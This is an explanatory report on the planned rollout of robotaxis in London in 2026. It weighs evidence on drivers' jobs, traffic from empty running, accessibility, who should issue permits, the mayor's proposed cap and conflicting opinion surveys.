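Drivers' unions have protested outside the London offices of Wayve and Waymo. On 24 June 2026, members of the Independent Workers' Union of Great Britain (IWGB) interrupted a London Assembly Transport Committee hearing at City Hall, where both companies were giving evidence. The committee had to pause several times before security officers removed the protesters, according to TaxiPoint's *DRIVERLESS RIDEHAIL*. Some protesters asked why nobody had invited drivers to speak. The committee said in August that it had heard from representatives of the taxi and private hire trades during its investigation.

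Rez Kamyabi, a private hire driver who took part, said TfL was considering plans that could put tens of thousands of drivers out of work. He described driving as "a job that I'm skilled at and that I enjoy", despite everything wrong with the trade. The union's president, Alex Marshall, said drivers in Texas and New York had already halted the rollout there. But robotaxis carry passengers in Austin, which is hard to reconcile with his claim about Texas.

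The other unions want conditions more than a permanent ban. The ADCU asked for the trials to be paused until after a public consultation and independent studies of safety, jobs and equality. It noted that many private hire drivers are over 40 and could struggle to recover financially from losing their work. GMB, a general union that represents Uber drivers, wants no self-driving taxis until its driver members have agreed a "just transition", meaning a plan to protect workers whose jobs the technology threatens. TaxiPoint's *GMB Union urges safeguards for 300,000 private hire drivers* reports that the union accused TfL and the Department for Transport of doing nothing about this. The 300,000 figure covers drivers across Britain.

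Black cab drivers tend to be less worried. Steve McNamara of the Licensed Taxi Drivers' Association called robotaxis "a solution looking for a problem" in The Independent's *London black cab drivers react to news robotaxis are set to launch*. He doubts they would have any advantage on London's tangled roads. Frank O'Beirne, a black cab driver for 14 years, told the newspaper about two blind passengers he took to a Chinese restaurant near Leicester Square. He parked, walked them across the street and found the restaurant in the basement of a casino.

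McNamara's scepticism and the private hire unions' fears can't both be fully right, because cars that can't cope with London won't take many jobs. The two trades probably disagree because they sell different services. Minicab trips are usually booked from one address to another, which is what an RT6 is designed for. Black cab drivers also pick up people in the street and help passengers who need more than a lift, which a robotaxi can't easily copy. But they take app bookings too, through Freenow among others, and Uber's growth has already shown that drivers without the Knowledge can win many of their customers.

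### When extra cars take trips from drivers

How much work robotaxis take from drivers depends largely on how busy the drivers are. Suppose that on a rainy Friday evening 100 people in part of Brent want a car within the hour, and nearby drivers can carry 80 of them. Ten robotaxi trips would go to people who would otherwise have given up or taken the bus, and no driver would lose a fare. If only 50 people want a car on Tuesday afternoon and the drivers can still carry 80, nearly all of the ten robotaxi trips would replace trips that drivers would have been paid for.

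If competition for fares is as fierce as Baker describes, hours like the one on Tuesday must be common. A human driver can go home when business is slow, but a company that already owns a robotaxi gains by sending it out whenever the fare covers the cost of charging and wear. Cars bought to relieve the Friday shortage would therefore also compete with drivers on Tuesday.

Lower fares would increase the total number of trips, but drivers could still lose work. If a market grew from 100 trips to 114 and robotaxis carried 30 of them, drivers would carry 84, down from 100. Lyft has said its fares would probably start at about the same level as fares for cars with drivers. City AM's *Cabbies face robotaxi squeeze as Addison Lee boss warns of 'predatory pricing'* mentions forecasts that robotaxi fares could be up to 20 per cent lower. Liam Griffin, who runs the London car service Addison Lee, fears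 that richer companies will sell rides at a loss to win customers. He wants a minimum fare, as black cabs already have, although he expects Addison Lee to offer robotaxis too.

The arrival of ride-hailing apps suggests that a market can grow while some of its workers lose out. Between 2013/14 and 2024/25, the total number of taxi and private hire drivers in London rose by about 32,000, while the number of black cab drivers fell by almost 9,000. The apps weren't the only cause of that fall.

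In a hybrid network, the app company also decides who gets which trip. UCLA Anderson Review's *Uber's Conundrum* describes a simulation of New York by Francisco Castro, Jian Gao and Sébastien Martin. They used 1.1 million real midday trips from January 2020 to predict how drivers would react as the company added self-driving cars. In the simulation, the company tended to give those cars priority because it had already paid for them. Drivers earned less and some left, at times faster than new cars arrived to replace them.

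In the simulation, 93 per cent of customers got a ride when there were 13,000 human drivers, compared with 84 per cent when there were 9,000 self-driving cars and no drivers. Waits grew by about a minute in Times Square and by an average of 20 minutes in some suburbs. Freenow's promise of faster pick-ups therefore depends on its drivers staying. The simulation doesn't predict what will happen in London, and the article mentions other research in which drivers do no worse, or even gain, if the company assigns trips differently.

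Lyft plans to own its European robotaxis, so it would have the same incentive to keep them busy. Freenow could make its promise more credible by offering each booking to human drivers first and sending an RT6 only if none could arrive within, say, eight minutes. Lyft would then have to pay for cars that stood idle when demand was low. Freenow doesn't appear to have published such a rule.

### From tens of cars to thousands

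There is about one RT6 in Brent for every 4,400 licensed private hire drivers in London. But a robotaxi can work longer than a person, and the UCLA article supposes that one might replace three drivers. The table applies this ratio to London and assumes the worst case for drivers, in which every robotaxi trip is one that a private hire driver would have had.

| Robotaxis in London | Equivalent number of drivers | Share of private hire drivers |
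|---|---|---|
| 24 | 72 | 0.07% |
| 100 | 300 | 0.3% |
| 1,000 | 3,000 | 2.8% |
| 5,000 | 15,000 | 14% |
| 10,000 | 30,000 | 28% |

The tens of vehicles that O'Gorman expects over the next year or two would hardly affect the trade, even if Uber and Waymo each ran as many. The cars also save no labour while they carry safety operators. If each robotaxi did the work of three drivers, it would take at least 6,700 robotaxis to eliminate Kamyabi's "tens of thousands" of jobs, assuming that means 20,000 or more. Fewer might be enough, because many licensed drivers work part-time and a busy robotaxi might do the work of more than three of them.

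The table can be roughly checked against figures from San Francisco. Waymo provides about one in four ride-hailing trips there, according to TaxiPoint's *London Assembly launches investigation into driverless taxi rollout*, and its officials have put its fleet in the city at 1,000 cars. San Francisco has a little over 800,000 people, so London would need around 11,000 or 12,000 cars to have the same number per person. In the table, a fleet of that size would do the work of about a third of private hire drivers, which is close enough to Waymo's quarter of trips in San Francisco to suggest that the table isn't wildly wrong.

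Thousands of robotaxis would affect drivers unevenly, because companies would send the cars first to places with many short, profitable trips. A driver who depends on evenings in Soho could lose much of the week's income, while one in Bromley might notice no change until Soho drivers moved there to look for work.

How quickly robotaxis arrive matters as much as how many there eventually are. If London reached 1,000 robotaxis over five years, they would take over the work of about 600 drivers a year, which ordinary departures from such a large trade could probably absorb. The trade body techUK expects a gradual introduction, with human drivers working alongside the cars for years. The start in London may be gradual, because no driverless service can open without a national permit and TfL's consent. But growth isn't always gradual once a service works. Quartz reported that Waymo quadrupled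 its trips in 2025.

### What happened to drivers in Wuhan and America

The evidence most relevant to Freenow's partner comes from Wuhan, where researchers used more than 200,000 daily records of taxi drivers and their income to estimate the short-run effect of Apollo Go. They found that it cut drivers' average daily income by 10.9 per cent. Their method, difference-in-differences, compares the change in income among drivers exposed to the robotaxis with the change in a comparison group over the same period. A recession or a wet month that reduces everybody's takings equally therefore doesn't affect the result.

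The method works only if the two groups would otherwise have followed the same trend. It can also understate the damage if drivers who lose customers move into the comparison group's streets and take work there. A short-run estimate doesn't show how many drivers eventually left or whether the rest recovered.

Apollo Go's effect on Wuhan's taxi trade looks large for the size of its fleet. In 2024 it had just over 500 cars in the city of 13.7 million people, according to Digital Watch's *Driverless taxis gain traction in Wuhan amid controversy and competition*. Taxi firms were complaining of lost income and had petitioned the city to restrict the service. Low fares probably explain part of the effect, since they let a small fleet attract many customers and may have pushed other fares down. If Lyft charges about as much as a minicab, each robotaxi in London should do less harm to drivers than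 in Wuhan. Even so, Wuhan's experience suggests that a few hundred cars could have an effect.

Other research supports Freenow's view. One ride-hailing app assigned robotaxis almost at random among customers who asked for them, so researchers could compare people who got one with similar people who didn't. After a robotaxi ride, customers took 23.2 per cent more rides a week in total. They didn't cut back on rides with human drivers, and in areas with robotaxis they took more of them.

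This and the Wuhan result can both be true. A customer's extra rides on one app may replace trips with another app or in a taxi hailed on the street, so the app's own drivers would gain work that other drivers lost. Some customers may also have been trying robotaxis for the novelty. In London, Freenow's drivers might do reasonably well out of the RT6 while drivers who work only for Freenow's rivals lose work.

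American figures cover more cities but are weaker evidence that robotaxis caused the changes. Gridwise Analytics (2026), which tracks drivers' earnings, compared Atlanta, Austin, Los Angeles, Phoenix and San Francisco with the whole country. Drivers' trips per hour fell by 5.32 per cent in the five cities and by 2.56 per cent nationwide. The Rideshare Guy's *New Data Shows AVs Are Cutting Into Rideshare Driver Pay* reports that hourly pay in San Francisco fell by 6.9 per cent in the year to July 2025 but rose by 1 per cent nationally.

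Newer data look better for drivers. Gridwise's *Robotaxis are active in more cities than ever* found that San Francisco drivers earned 16 per cent more per quarter in the spring of 2026 than two years earlier. The median price of a ride there was still $16.95, but the platforms' typical fee had fallen from $3.10 to $1.64. Uber and Lyft may have given up some income to keep drivers from leaving. Quarterly earnings also depend on hours, so some drivers may have left while the others worked longer.

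Gridwise says it can't separate the effect of robotaxis from everything else that changed in those cities. Companies put robotaxis in unusual places, and driver pay in San Francisco might have moved differently from the national average even without them. The Wuhan study deserves more weight for London because it measured how Baidu's own cars affected drivers' income, using a comparison designed to isolate that effect.

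### The proposal for a fair transition

In its October report, the London Assembly's transport committee recommended that drivers get help before robotaxis spread. Caroline Russell wrote in the foreword that private hire drivers were "desperately worried for their livelihoods" and that TfL should seek a fair transition and funding for the trade. GMB welcomed the recommendation. It wants retraining and help moving to other jobs, with work on the plan starting before deployment, according to GMB London's *TfL urged to ensure London drivers are 'not left behind'*.

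The cost of retraining drivers would depend on how many needed help. If 1,000 robotaxis displaced 3,000 drivers and retraining cost £5,000 each, the total would be £15 million. If each car made 20 trips a day, a levy of 50p per trip would raise about £3.7 million a year and cover the bill in just over four years. Drivers would need the money at the start, so somebody would have to advance it.

TfL couldn't make such a levy a condition of its consent. It could ask companies for a contribution in the talks beforehand, pay from its own budget or ask the government for money. A company that wants consent might well agree to pay, but TfL would have trouble enforcing the promise once the cars were on the road.

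TaxiPoint reported that Mayor Sadiq Khan, who also wants to cap the number of robotaxis, has referred the question of drivers' jobs to his AI and Jobs Taskforce, an independent group chaired by Martha Lane Fox. In August, before the committee published its proposal, he said the scale and timing of the effects were uncertain and that TfL would keep working with the trades, unions, government and developers. He also pointed to TfL's existing plan to stop the decline in black cab drivers, according to TaxiPoint's *Mayor says London black cabs offer 'unique service'* (2026).

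techUK replied to the committee's report that the change should involve workers and their representatives from the start, and that self-driving vehicles would create jobs in manufacturing, maintenance and AI. It didn't offer money for drivers. TfL is drafting its guidance on consent with the committee's recommendations in mind, according to Wright, but by early December neither TfL nor the government appeared to have answered the proposal for a funded transition.

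## Traffic, access and city powers: the dispute of autumn 2026

The London Assembly's transport committee published a report on 12 October 2026 that raised job losses among other objections to driverless taxis. The committee concluded that it had not heard enough evidence that London should welcome them, Wright reported. It doubted that American safety figures would hold in London, but many of its other objections would apply even if the cars never crashed. Thomas Ableman, a former strategy director at TfL, told the committee that people always start by asking whether robotaxis are safe and so never ask whether they are useful, according to Visavadia.

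The committee questioned both sides at its hearing on 24 June. The London Assembly had announced that the first panel would include the London Cycling Campaign and Transport for All, a disabled people's organisation, and that the second would consist of Wayve, Waymo and Danny O'Gorman of Freenow.

### How far robotaxis drive empty

Every taxi drives some distance without a passenger, on its way to a pick-up, between bookings or back to a depot. The trade calls this empty running or deadheading. Awad Abdelhalim, a researcher at MIT, calculated Waymo's empty running from the quarterly figures the company must give California's regulator. Between August 2023 and December 2025, 46 per cent of the miles that Waymo's cars drove in the state were empty, MIT News reports. Infostart's *Tanulságos példa* (2026), a Hungarian summary of a Financial Times article, mistakenly gives this as 46 per cent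 of trips.

Matthew Raifman of the University of California, Berkeley, found that 44 per cent of the cars' miles were empty over a slightly shorter period. He also found that the cars drove two-thirds of those empty miles while waiting for a booking, according to *Autonomous vehicles were supposed to cut traffic*. That would be about 29 per cent of all their driving. The empty distance per trip has been falling, partly because Waymo's cars began using motorways. But the part driven while waiting stayed steady throughout Abdelhalim's study, Streetsblog California (2026) reported.

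Cars with drivers also run empty a lot. Earlier American research put the figure for Uber and Lyft at over 40 per cent, so Waymo may be only slightly worse. A Hunter College report found a bigger gap, with Waymo's cars in California driving 0.71 empty miles for every mile with a passenger, compared with 0.49 for Uber, Lyft and similar services in New York, according to Streetsblog NYC (2026). On those figures, a robotaxi drives about 15 per cent further to carry passengers the same distance. Differences between the cities may explain some of the gap, since a driver in Manhattan rarely has to go far for the next passenger.

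Charging adds to the problem. *Stay, Reposition, or Recharge* (2026), a study of managing electric robotaxi fleets, puts the range of Waymo's Jaguars at roughly 250 miles and says they must return to central depots to charge. If Freenow's depot were eight miles from the busiest streets and each car charged after every 200 miles, trips to and from the depot would make up 8 per cent of the driving.

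### Whether shared cars would replace private ones

The effect on traffic depends mostly on what passengers would have done without the robotaxi. The distance a car drives to carry them is

total distance = distance with passengers / (1 − empty share)

If a robotaxi runs empty for 46 per cent of its distance, Waymo's figure, a 10 km ride takes about 18.5 km of driving. The table subtracts the driving that the ride replaces, on the assumption that a minicab runs empty for 40 per cent of its distance.

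| How the passenger would have travelled | Driving avoided | Extra driving |
|---|---|---|
| Minicab | 16.7 km | 1.8 km |
| Own car | 10 km | 8.5 km |
| Bus, Tube, bicycle or on foot | none | 18.5 km |

Lyft and Freenow argue that shared cars can replace private ones. They mostly use "shared" to mean that different customers use the same car one after another. This should reduce the number of parked cars, but the table shows that it increases the number of moving cars, even if every passenger would otherwise have driven.

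Their claim could still be right if people sold their cars. Car owners tend to drive short trips that would be easy on foot or by bus because they have already paid for the car, whereas a robotaxi costs money every time. Suppose a household that drives 100 km a week sells its car. If it then travels 30 km a week by robotaxi and covers the rest some other way, the robotaxis drive about 56 km, and traffic falls. Traffic rises only if the household travels more than 54 km a week by robotaxi.

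In 2014 researchers at MIT claimed that ride-hailing could reduce car ownership and cut traffic, but two of them later backed away from that conclusion. The little evidence on robotaxi passengers is also discouraging. In a 2021 survey in China, half of the robotaxi passengers said they used to walk, cycle or take public transport, according to Clean Cities' *City dwellers committed to public transport, but ambivalent about robotaxis*. If that were true in London and the other half came from minicabs or their own cars, each 10 km ride would add 10 to 14 km of driving. But the Chinese fleets were small and new, and many of the passengers may have been riding for the novelty.

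Infostart reports that Wayve expects congestion to fall as its service grows, because the cars will choose better routes and more people will share rides. When two parties share a car, one journey replaces two, but Uber and Lyft have offered shared rides for years and most customers prefer to travel alone. Siddartha Khastgir of the University of Warwick expects sporadic jams after incidents but no general increase.

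### The mayor's targets and the buses

Mayor Sadiq Khan's transport strategy aims to cut traffic by 10 to 15 per cent and have Londoners make 80 per cent of their trips on foot, by bicycle or by public transport, both by 2041, as the London Assembly noted when it asked for evidence. A TfL spokesperson told Wright that self-driving cars "must support the aims of the Mayor's transport strategy" (*How will 'robotaxis' work in London?*).

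The two dozen RT6s in Brent make no measurable difference to either target. A fleet of 10,000 cars, each driving 300 km a day, would cover 3 million km a day, about 3.4 per cent of London's traffic, which is very roughly 20 billion vehicle miles a year. If all of this traffic were additional, it would undo between a quarter and a third of the planned reduction. The real figure would be lower, because some passengers would otherwise have used minicabs or private cars. The extra traffic would also be uneven, because companies send cars where the customers are, including central London, where the streets are already full.

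Ableman worries most about buses. According to CILT, the professional body for transport and logistics, he told the committee that an unlimited number of robotaxis could delay them, which would push more people into cars and delay the buses further. LabourList makes the same argument and adds that TfL is already cutting bus services, which hurts older, younger and working-class Londoners most. A full double-decker carries dozens of people, so a robotaxi that delays one can easily waste more of their time than it saves its single passenger. Ableman thinks the city has only a limited time to set rules, while the cars are still expensive and few.

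Data on empty running can't settle the argument with Lyft, because they don't show what passengers would have done otherwise. Freenow could ask passengers in the app straight after a booking, although people often guess badly. Changes in car ownership would be better evidence. If Lyft is right, ownership should fall faster in the parts of London that robotaxis serve than in similar areas without them, but researchers would need several years of data to see this. TfL could find out much sooner whether robotaxis slow buses, since it already tracks buses and could compare their speeds on streets with many robotaxis and streets with few.

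The committee wants compulsory monitoring of empty miles. The DVSA plans to collect these figures anyway, so it matters to London whether TfL gets them, broken down by street and hour. A company could also reduce empty driving by renting parking spaces where its cars can wait between bookings, since waiting was the largest part of Waymo's empty driving.

### Wheelchairs, emergencies and passengers in danger

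According to the London Assembly report, the self-driving cars on trial in London can't take a passenger who stays in a wheelchair. The companies also plan to run them without a driver, so nobody would be there to help an older or disabled person get in. The RT6's sliding doors and flat floor might make getting in easier for someone who can walk a few steps, but they don't lift a wheelchair into the car. Every black cab has room for a wheelchair and carries a ramp.

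The government and techUK say disabled people would be among those who gain most from self-driving vehicles. Simon Lightwood, the roads minister, said in *Passengers one step closer to booking taxi and bus-style self-driving vehicles* that the technology would open up independent travel for them. That may well be true for people who aren't allowed to drive because of blindness or epilepsy, provided they can find the car. But *Driverless cars don't see disabled people as people* (Giles, 2026) reports that disabled campaigners have doubts about safety and access, and see the cars as a diversion from making public transport accessible.

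Freenow's app offers both black cabs and robotaxis, so it could send a black cab to customers in wheelchairs. However, if robotaxis took enough business to make more black cab drivers quit, wheelchair users would wait longer than they do now. A better solution would be to have some robotaxis with ramps, plus staff at busy pick-up points. In a national poll, 70.2 per cent of adults said robotaxis must be fully accessible, according to Highways News' *Britons 'cautious but curious' about driverless taxis*. People can agree with that in a survey without paying for it, so it would be more informative to know how many would accept higher fares.

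The committee also asked how the companies would protect passengers in cases of assault, coercion or medical emergency, and found their plans unconvincing. A driver may notice that a passenger has collapsed, or that a drunk woman doesn't want to go home with the man who is helping her into the car. Remote staff could notice too through a camera, but they couldn't watch every car all the time, and many passengers wouldn't want them to. A panic button works only for people who can press it, and in Wuhan some who pressed it couldn't get through.

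The committee heard of "disjointed interactions" between the cars and the emergency services. Infostart mentions a robotaxi on test in London that drove into a police scene. Even a car that stops correctly for a siren can block a narrow street, where a human driver might mount the pavement to let a fire engine through. Remote staff could authorise a robotaxi to do the same, but perhaps not in the few seconds available. The committee recommended that the companies work more closely with the police and other emergency services, and said TfL's guidance must require clear plans for this and for passenger safety.

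The national permit rules already cover much of what the committee demands, including emergency plans and the needs of disabled passengers. The demands would add most on wheelchair access, because the companies could meet the national duty to report on it even if none of their vehicles could fit a wheelchair.

### Who should issue the permits

The committee's main proposal on city powers is to let TfL issue the permits itself instead of only consenting to them. Christine Calderato, TfL's strategy director, told the committee that TfL had no further role "once vehicles are out on the street". Caroline Russell accused the government of having "stepped in on London's devolved powers", in *Ministers urged to give TfL final say on driverless taxis*. TaxiPoint's *Who should control London's robocabs?* reported that the arrival of Baidu's cars in Brent gave the taxi trade a new reason to ask for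 the same change.

The government defends a national permit mainly by arguing that safety standards and expertise should be the same everywhere, and it considers local consent enough to make services fit local priorities. techUK agrees, and warned in its reply to the committee that if London set its own rules, other cities would do the same, creating a patchwork of rules that slowed everybody down. It also objected to the committee's wish for a stricter safety standard than the national one of a careful and competent driver. techUK wrote that the government had recently considered and rejected that idea, and that a separate standard would stop investment in London without making anyone safer.

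techUK has the better argument on the safety standard. An RT6 needs the same brakes and software in Leeds as in London, and TfL would have to hire specialists to repeat what the Vehicle Certification Agency does. London's streets are unusual, but national inspectors can test the car on them.

Its argument is weaker on how a service runs from day to day. TfL manages the main roads and the buses, and would notice before any national agency if thirty empty cars were circling a hospital every evening. Under the current rules, it could then complain to the DVSA. Parliament could leave the approval of cars with the national agencies and make TfL responsible only for the passenger permit, with the power to set conditions on areas, hours and numbers. This is close to how London regulates minicabs, which must meet national vehicle standards and also need a licence from TfL.

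techUK also pointed to economic benefits, citing an estimate that automated passenger services could add £2.1 billion to the economy by 2050. Even if that is a yearly figure for London alone, it is less than half a per cent of the city's economic output.

The outcome may depend on national politics. Keir Starmer's government wanted a fast rollout, but Andy Burnham's, which took over in the summer, seems uneasy about the pace, according to Wright. Burnham, a former mayor of Greater Manchester, favours giving cities more power. The committee wants the change made when the Automated Vehicles Act takes full effect. Waymo, at least, is preparing to deal with the city either way. In September it published a "Vision for London" in which it promised to earn London's consent.

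### Khan's cap and the Assembly's motion

In early November, Khan went beyond the permit question and called for a limit on the number of robotaxis. According to Eastern Eye, he told The Guardian that he didn't want "a big bang without proper regulation" and that London, with its narrow roads and almost 10 million people, wasn't San Francisco. He mentioned congestion, air quality and drivers' livelihoods. The air quality argument is the weakest of the three because electric robotaxis have no exhaust fumes, although their tyres and brakes still produce particles.

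London has no cap on taxis or minicabs either, and the city has already asked for the power to set one, according to UA.News. TfL's commissioner, Andy Lord, has said private hire numbers are heading for "unsustainable" levels, according to OnLondon's *'Robocars' will have to obey London rules, says TfL chief Andy Lord*. He complained that the government had done nothing to cap them or to stop drivers licensed elsewhere from working in London. A cap on robotaxis alone would leave most of that problem unsolved.

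TfL limited Uber and Wayve to 15 cars in August, which puzzled the taxi trade. TaxiPoint's *London 'robocab' cap sparks awkward question* points out that TfL had maintained for more than a decade that licensing authorities couldn't restrict the number of minicabs. For driverless cars, TfL could achieve a similar effect to a cap by refusing consent to large fleets, but only company by company. If Uber, Waymo and Freenow each had consent for 500 cars, TfL would need good written reasons to refuse a fourth company the same number.

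A cap is also an imprecise way to control traffic. A thousand cars that park between bookings could cause less traffic than 700 that keep driving, and limiting or charging for empty kilometres would give companies a reason to park. But TfL can enforce a cap by counting cars, and a cap allows time to find out how they affect the city.

On 3 December the London Assembly called on the mayor and TfL to study a model that would put public transport first, according to its *Research required on other uses for autonomous vehicle technology* (2026). The motion isn't binding. It follows the committee's argument in its report that London should start from its transport problems and then ask what the technology could do about them.

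Oslo, the usual example, puts self-driving vehicles in areas with little public transport and lighter traffic. EC1 Echo reported that a senior Assembly member called driverless taxis a "huge opportunity" to connect parts of outer London, provided they didn't add to congestion. TfL could, for instance, pay Freenow to carry people between a Tube station and an estate that has one bus an hour. The cars would still often run empty, because most evening passengers travel away from the station and the cars have to come back. But the service would connect people to the trains rather than compete with them, and TfL could write its conditions into the contract without new powers over permits.

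### What the Brent protesters objected to

The best-known protest in Brent, held in Harlesden in the south of the borough in May 2026, was against Waymo's cars and took place before Baidu's tests began. The Brent Green Party, the drivers' union ADCU and a group called Pull the Plug supported the campaigners, according to *London Mayor's Inquiry into Robotaxis* (2026), a post on the local blog Wembley Matters. Two councillors, Amandine Alexandre of Harlesden and Suzanne Gallagher of Kilburn, were leading the campaign.

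Wembley Matters also published the campaign's objections. The campaigners said the cars struggled with sirens, police barriers and unpredictable pedestrians in places such as Harlesden. They complained that nobody had properly consulted Brent residents about the trial, and they feared a "two-tier" justice system in which companies' AI would escape the laws that apply to everyone else. Those objections were about Waymo's trial, and only the one about extra traffic also explicitly covered "any other" self-driving cars, and therefore Baidu's.

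Most of the objections still apply to the RT6. The campaigners have a point about consultation, since the law doesn't require any. Their argument about justice is weaker as long as each car has a safety operator who is responsible for the driving. Once the operators leave, the fear becomes more reasonable, because a fine matters less to a company than to a minicab driver.

### Why the opinion surveys disagree

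Both sides can cite a survey. Freenow's poll in March found a majority likely to try a robotaxi, whereas research by HPI, a company that sells data on used cars, found that almost four in five Londoners wouldn't feel comfortable in a driverless vehicle (GB News' *London watchdog investigates robotaxi plans amid public safety concerns*). The GLA's *Autonomous Vehicles Polling* (2026), which YouGov carried out for the transport committee, also found more opposition than support. GB News' *Britons avoid driverless cars despite major brands launching trials across London soon* (2026) covers a fourth survey, a national one by the price comparison site Go.Compare.

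| Sponsor | Who answered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Go.Compare, January 2026 | 2,000 UK adults | 46% would not feel safe in a driverless taxi |
| Freenow, March 2026 | 3,001 people | 58% likely to try a self-driving car |
| GLA, June 2026 | 1,053 Londoners | 29% likely to use one; 29% support them, 42% oppose |
| HPI | Londoners | Almost 80% not comfortable without a driver; 21% trust the technology |

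Freenow's and HPI's results are compatible. If both were accurate for the same people, at least 37 per cent of them would have to be both likely to try a robotaxi and uncomfortable about it, since 58 and 79 add up to 137. That is quite believable, because plenty of people choose to do things that make them uneasy. Uber and Wayve say 100,000 Londoners are on their waiting list, and Infostart suspects that most of them are curious rather than in need of a ride.

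The gap between Freenow's survey and the GLA's is harder to explain, because both asked how likely people were to get into one of these cars, and Freenow's figure was twice as high. The gap is too large to be due to chance, since random samples of that size would have a margin of error of about two percentage points for Freenow's survey and three for the GLA's. Leaving out the 11 per cent or so who chose "don't know" in the GLA survey makes little difference either, as it only raises the GLA's figure from 29 per cent to 33.

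The wording probably matters more. "Try" can mean a single ride, perhaps a free one, while "use" suggests a habit. YouGov also described the cars as operated for a ridesharing company, which may put off people who dislike Uber. Earlier questions can also affect the answers, because somebody who has just read about shorter waits will answer differently from somebody who has just read about collisions.

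A sponsor can get a convenient number through its choice of question, without falsifying anything. Freenow wants customers and investors to expect demand, so it has good reason to ask about trying the cars and to publicise the answer. The committee was already sceptical, and it asked whether people supported the cars in principle, a question that invites an opinion about the city as a whole. The GLA's survey is the most useful for judging public opinion in London because its sample represents adult Londoners and the GLA published the exact questions. Freenow's survey may still be the better guide to how many people will book a first ride.

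The GLA's results give little support to the traffic argument. When YouGov let people choose up to three main concerns, 48 per cent picked the car's ability to respond to unexpected situations, 25 per cent picked job losses and only 6 per cent picked congestion. Londoners may care more about safety than about delays, and few of them have been stuck behind a robotaxi. Inner Londoners were more likely than others to support the cars, and Clean Cities also found more support in city centres (40 per cent) than in suburbs (34 per cent). Companies would therefore find their most willing customers where the roads are busiest and the buses most frequent.
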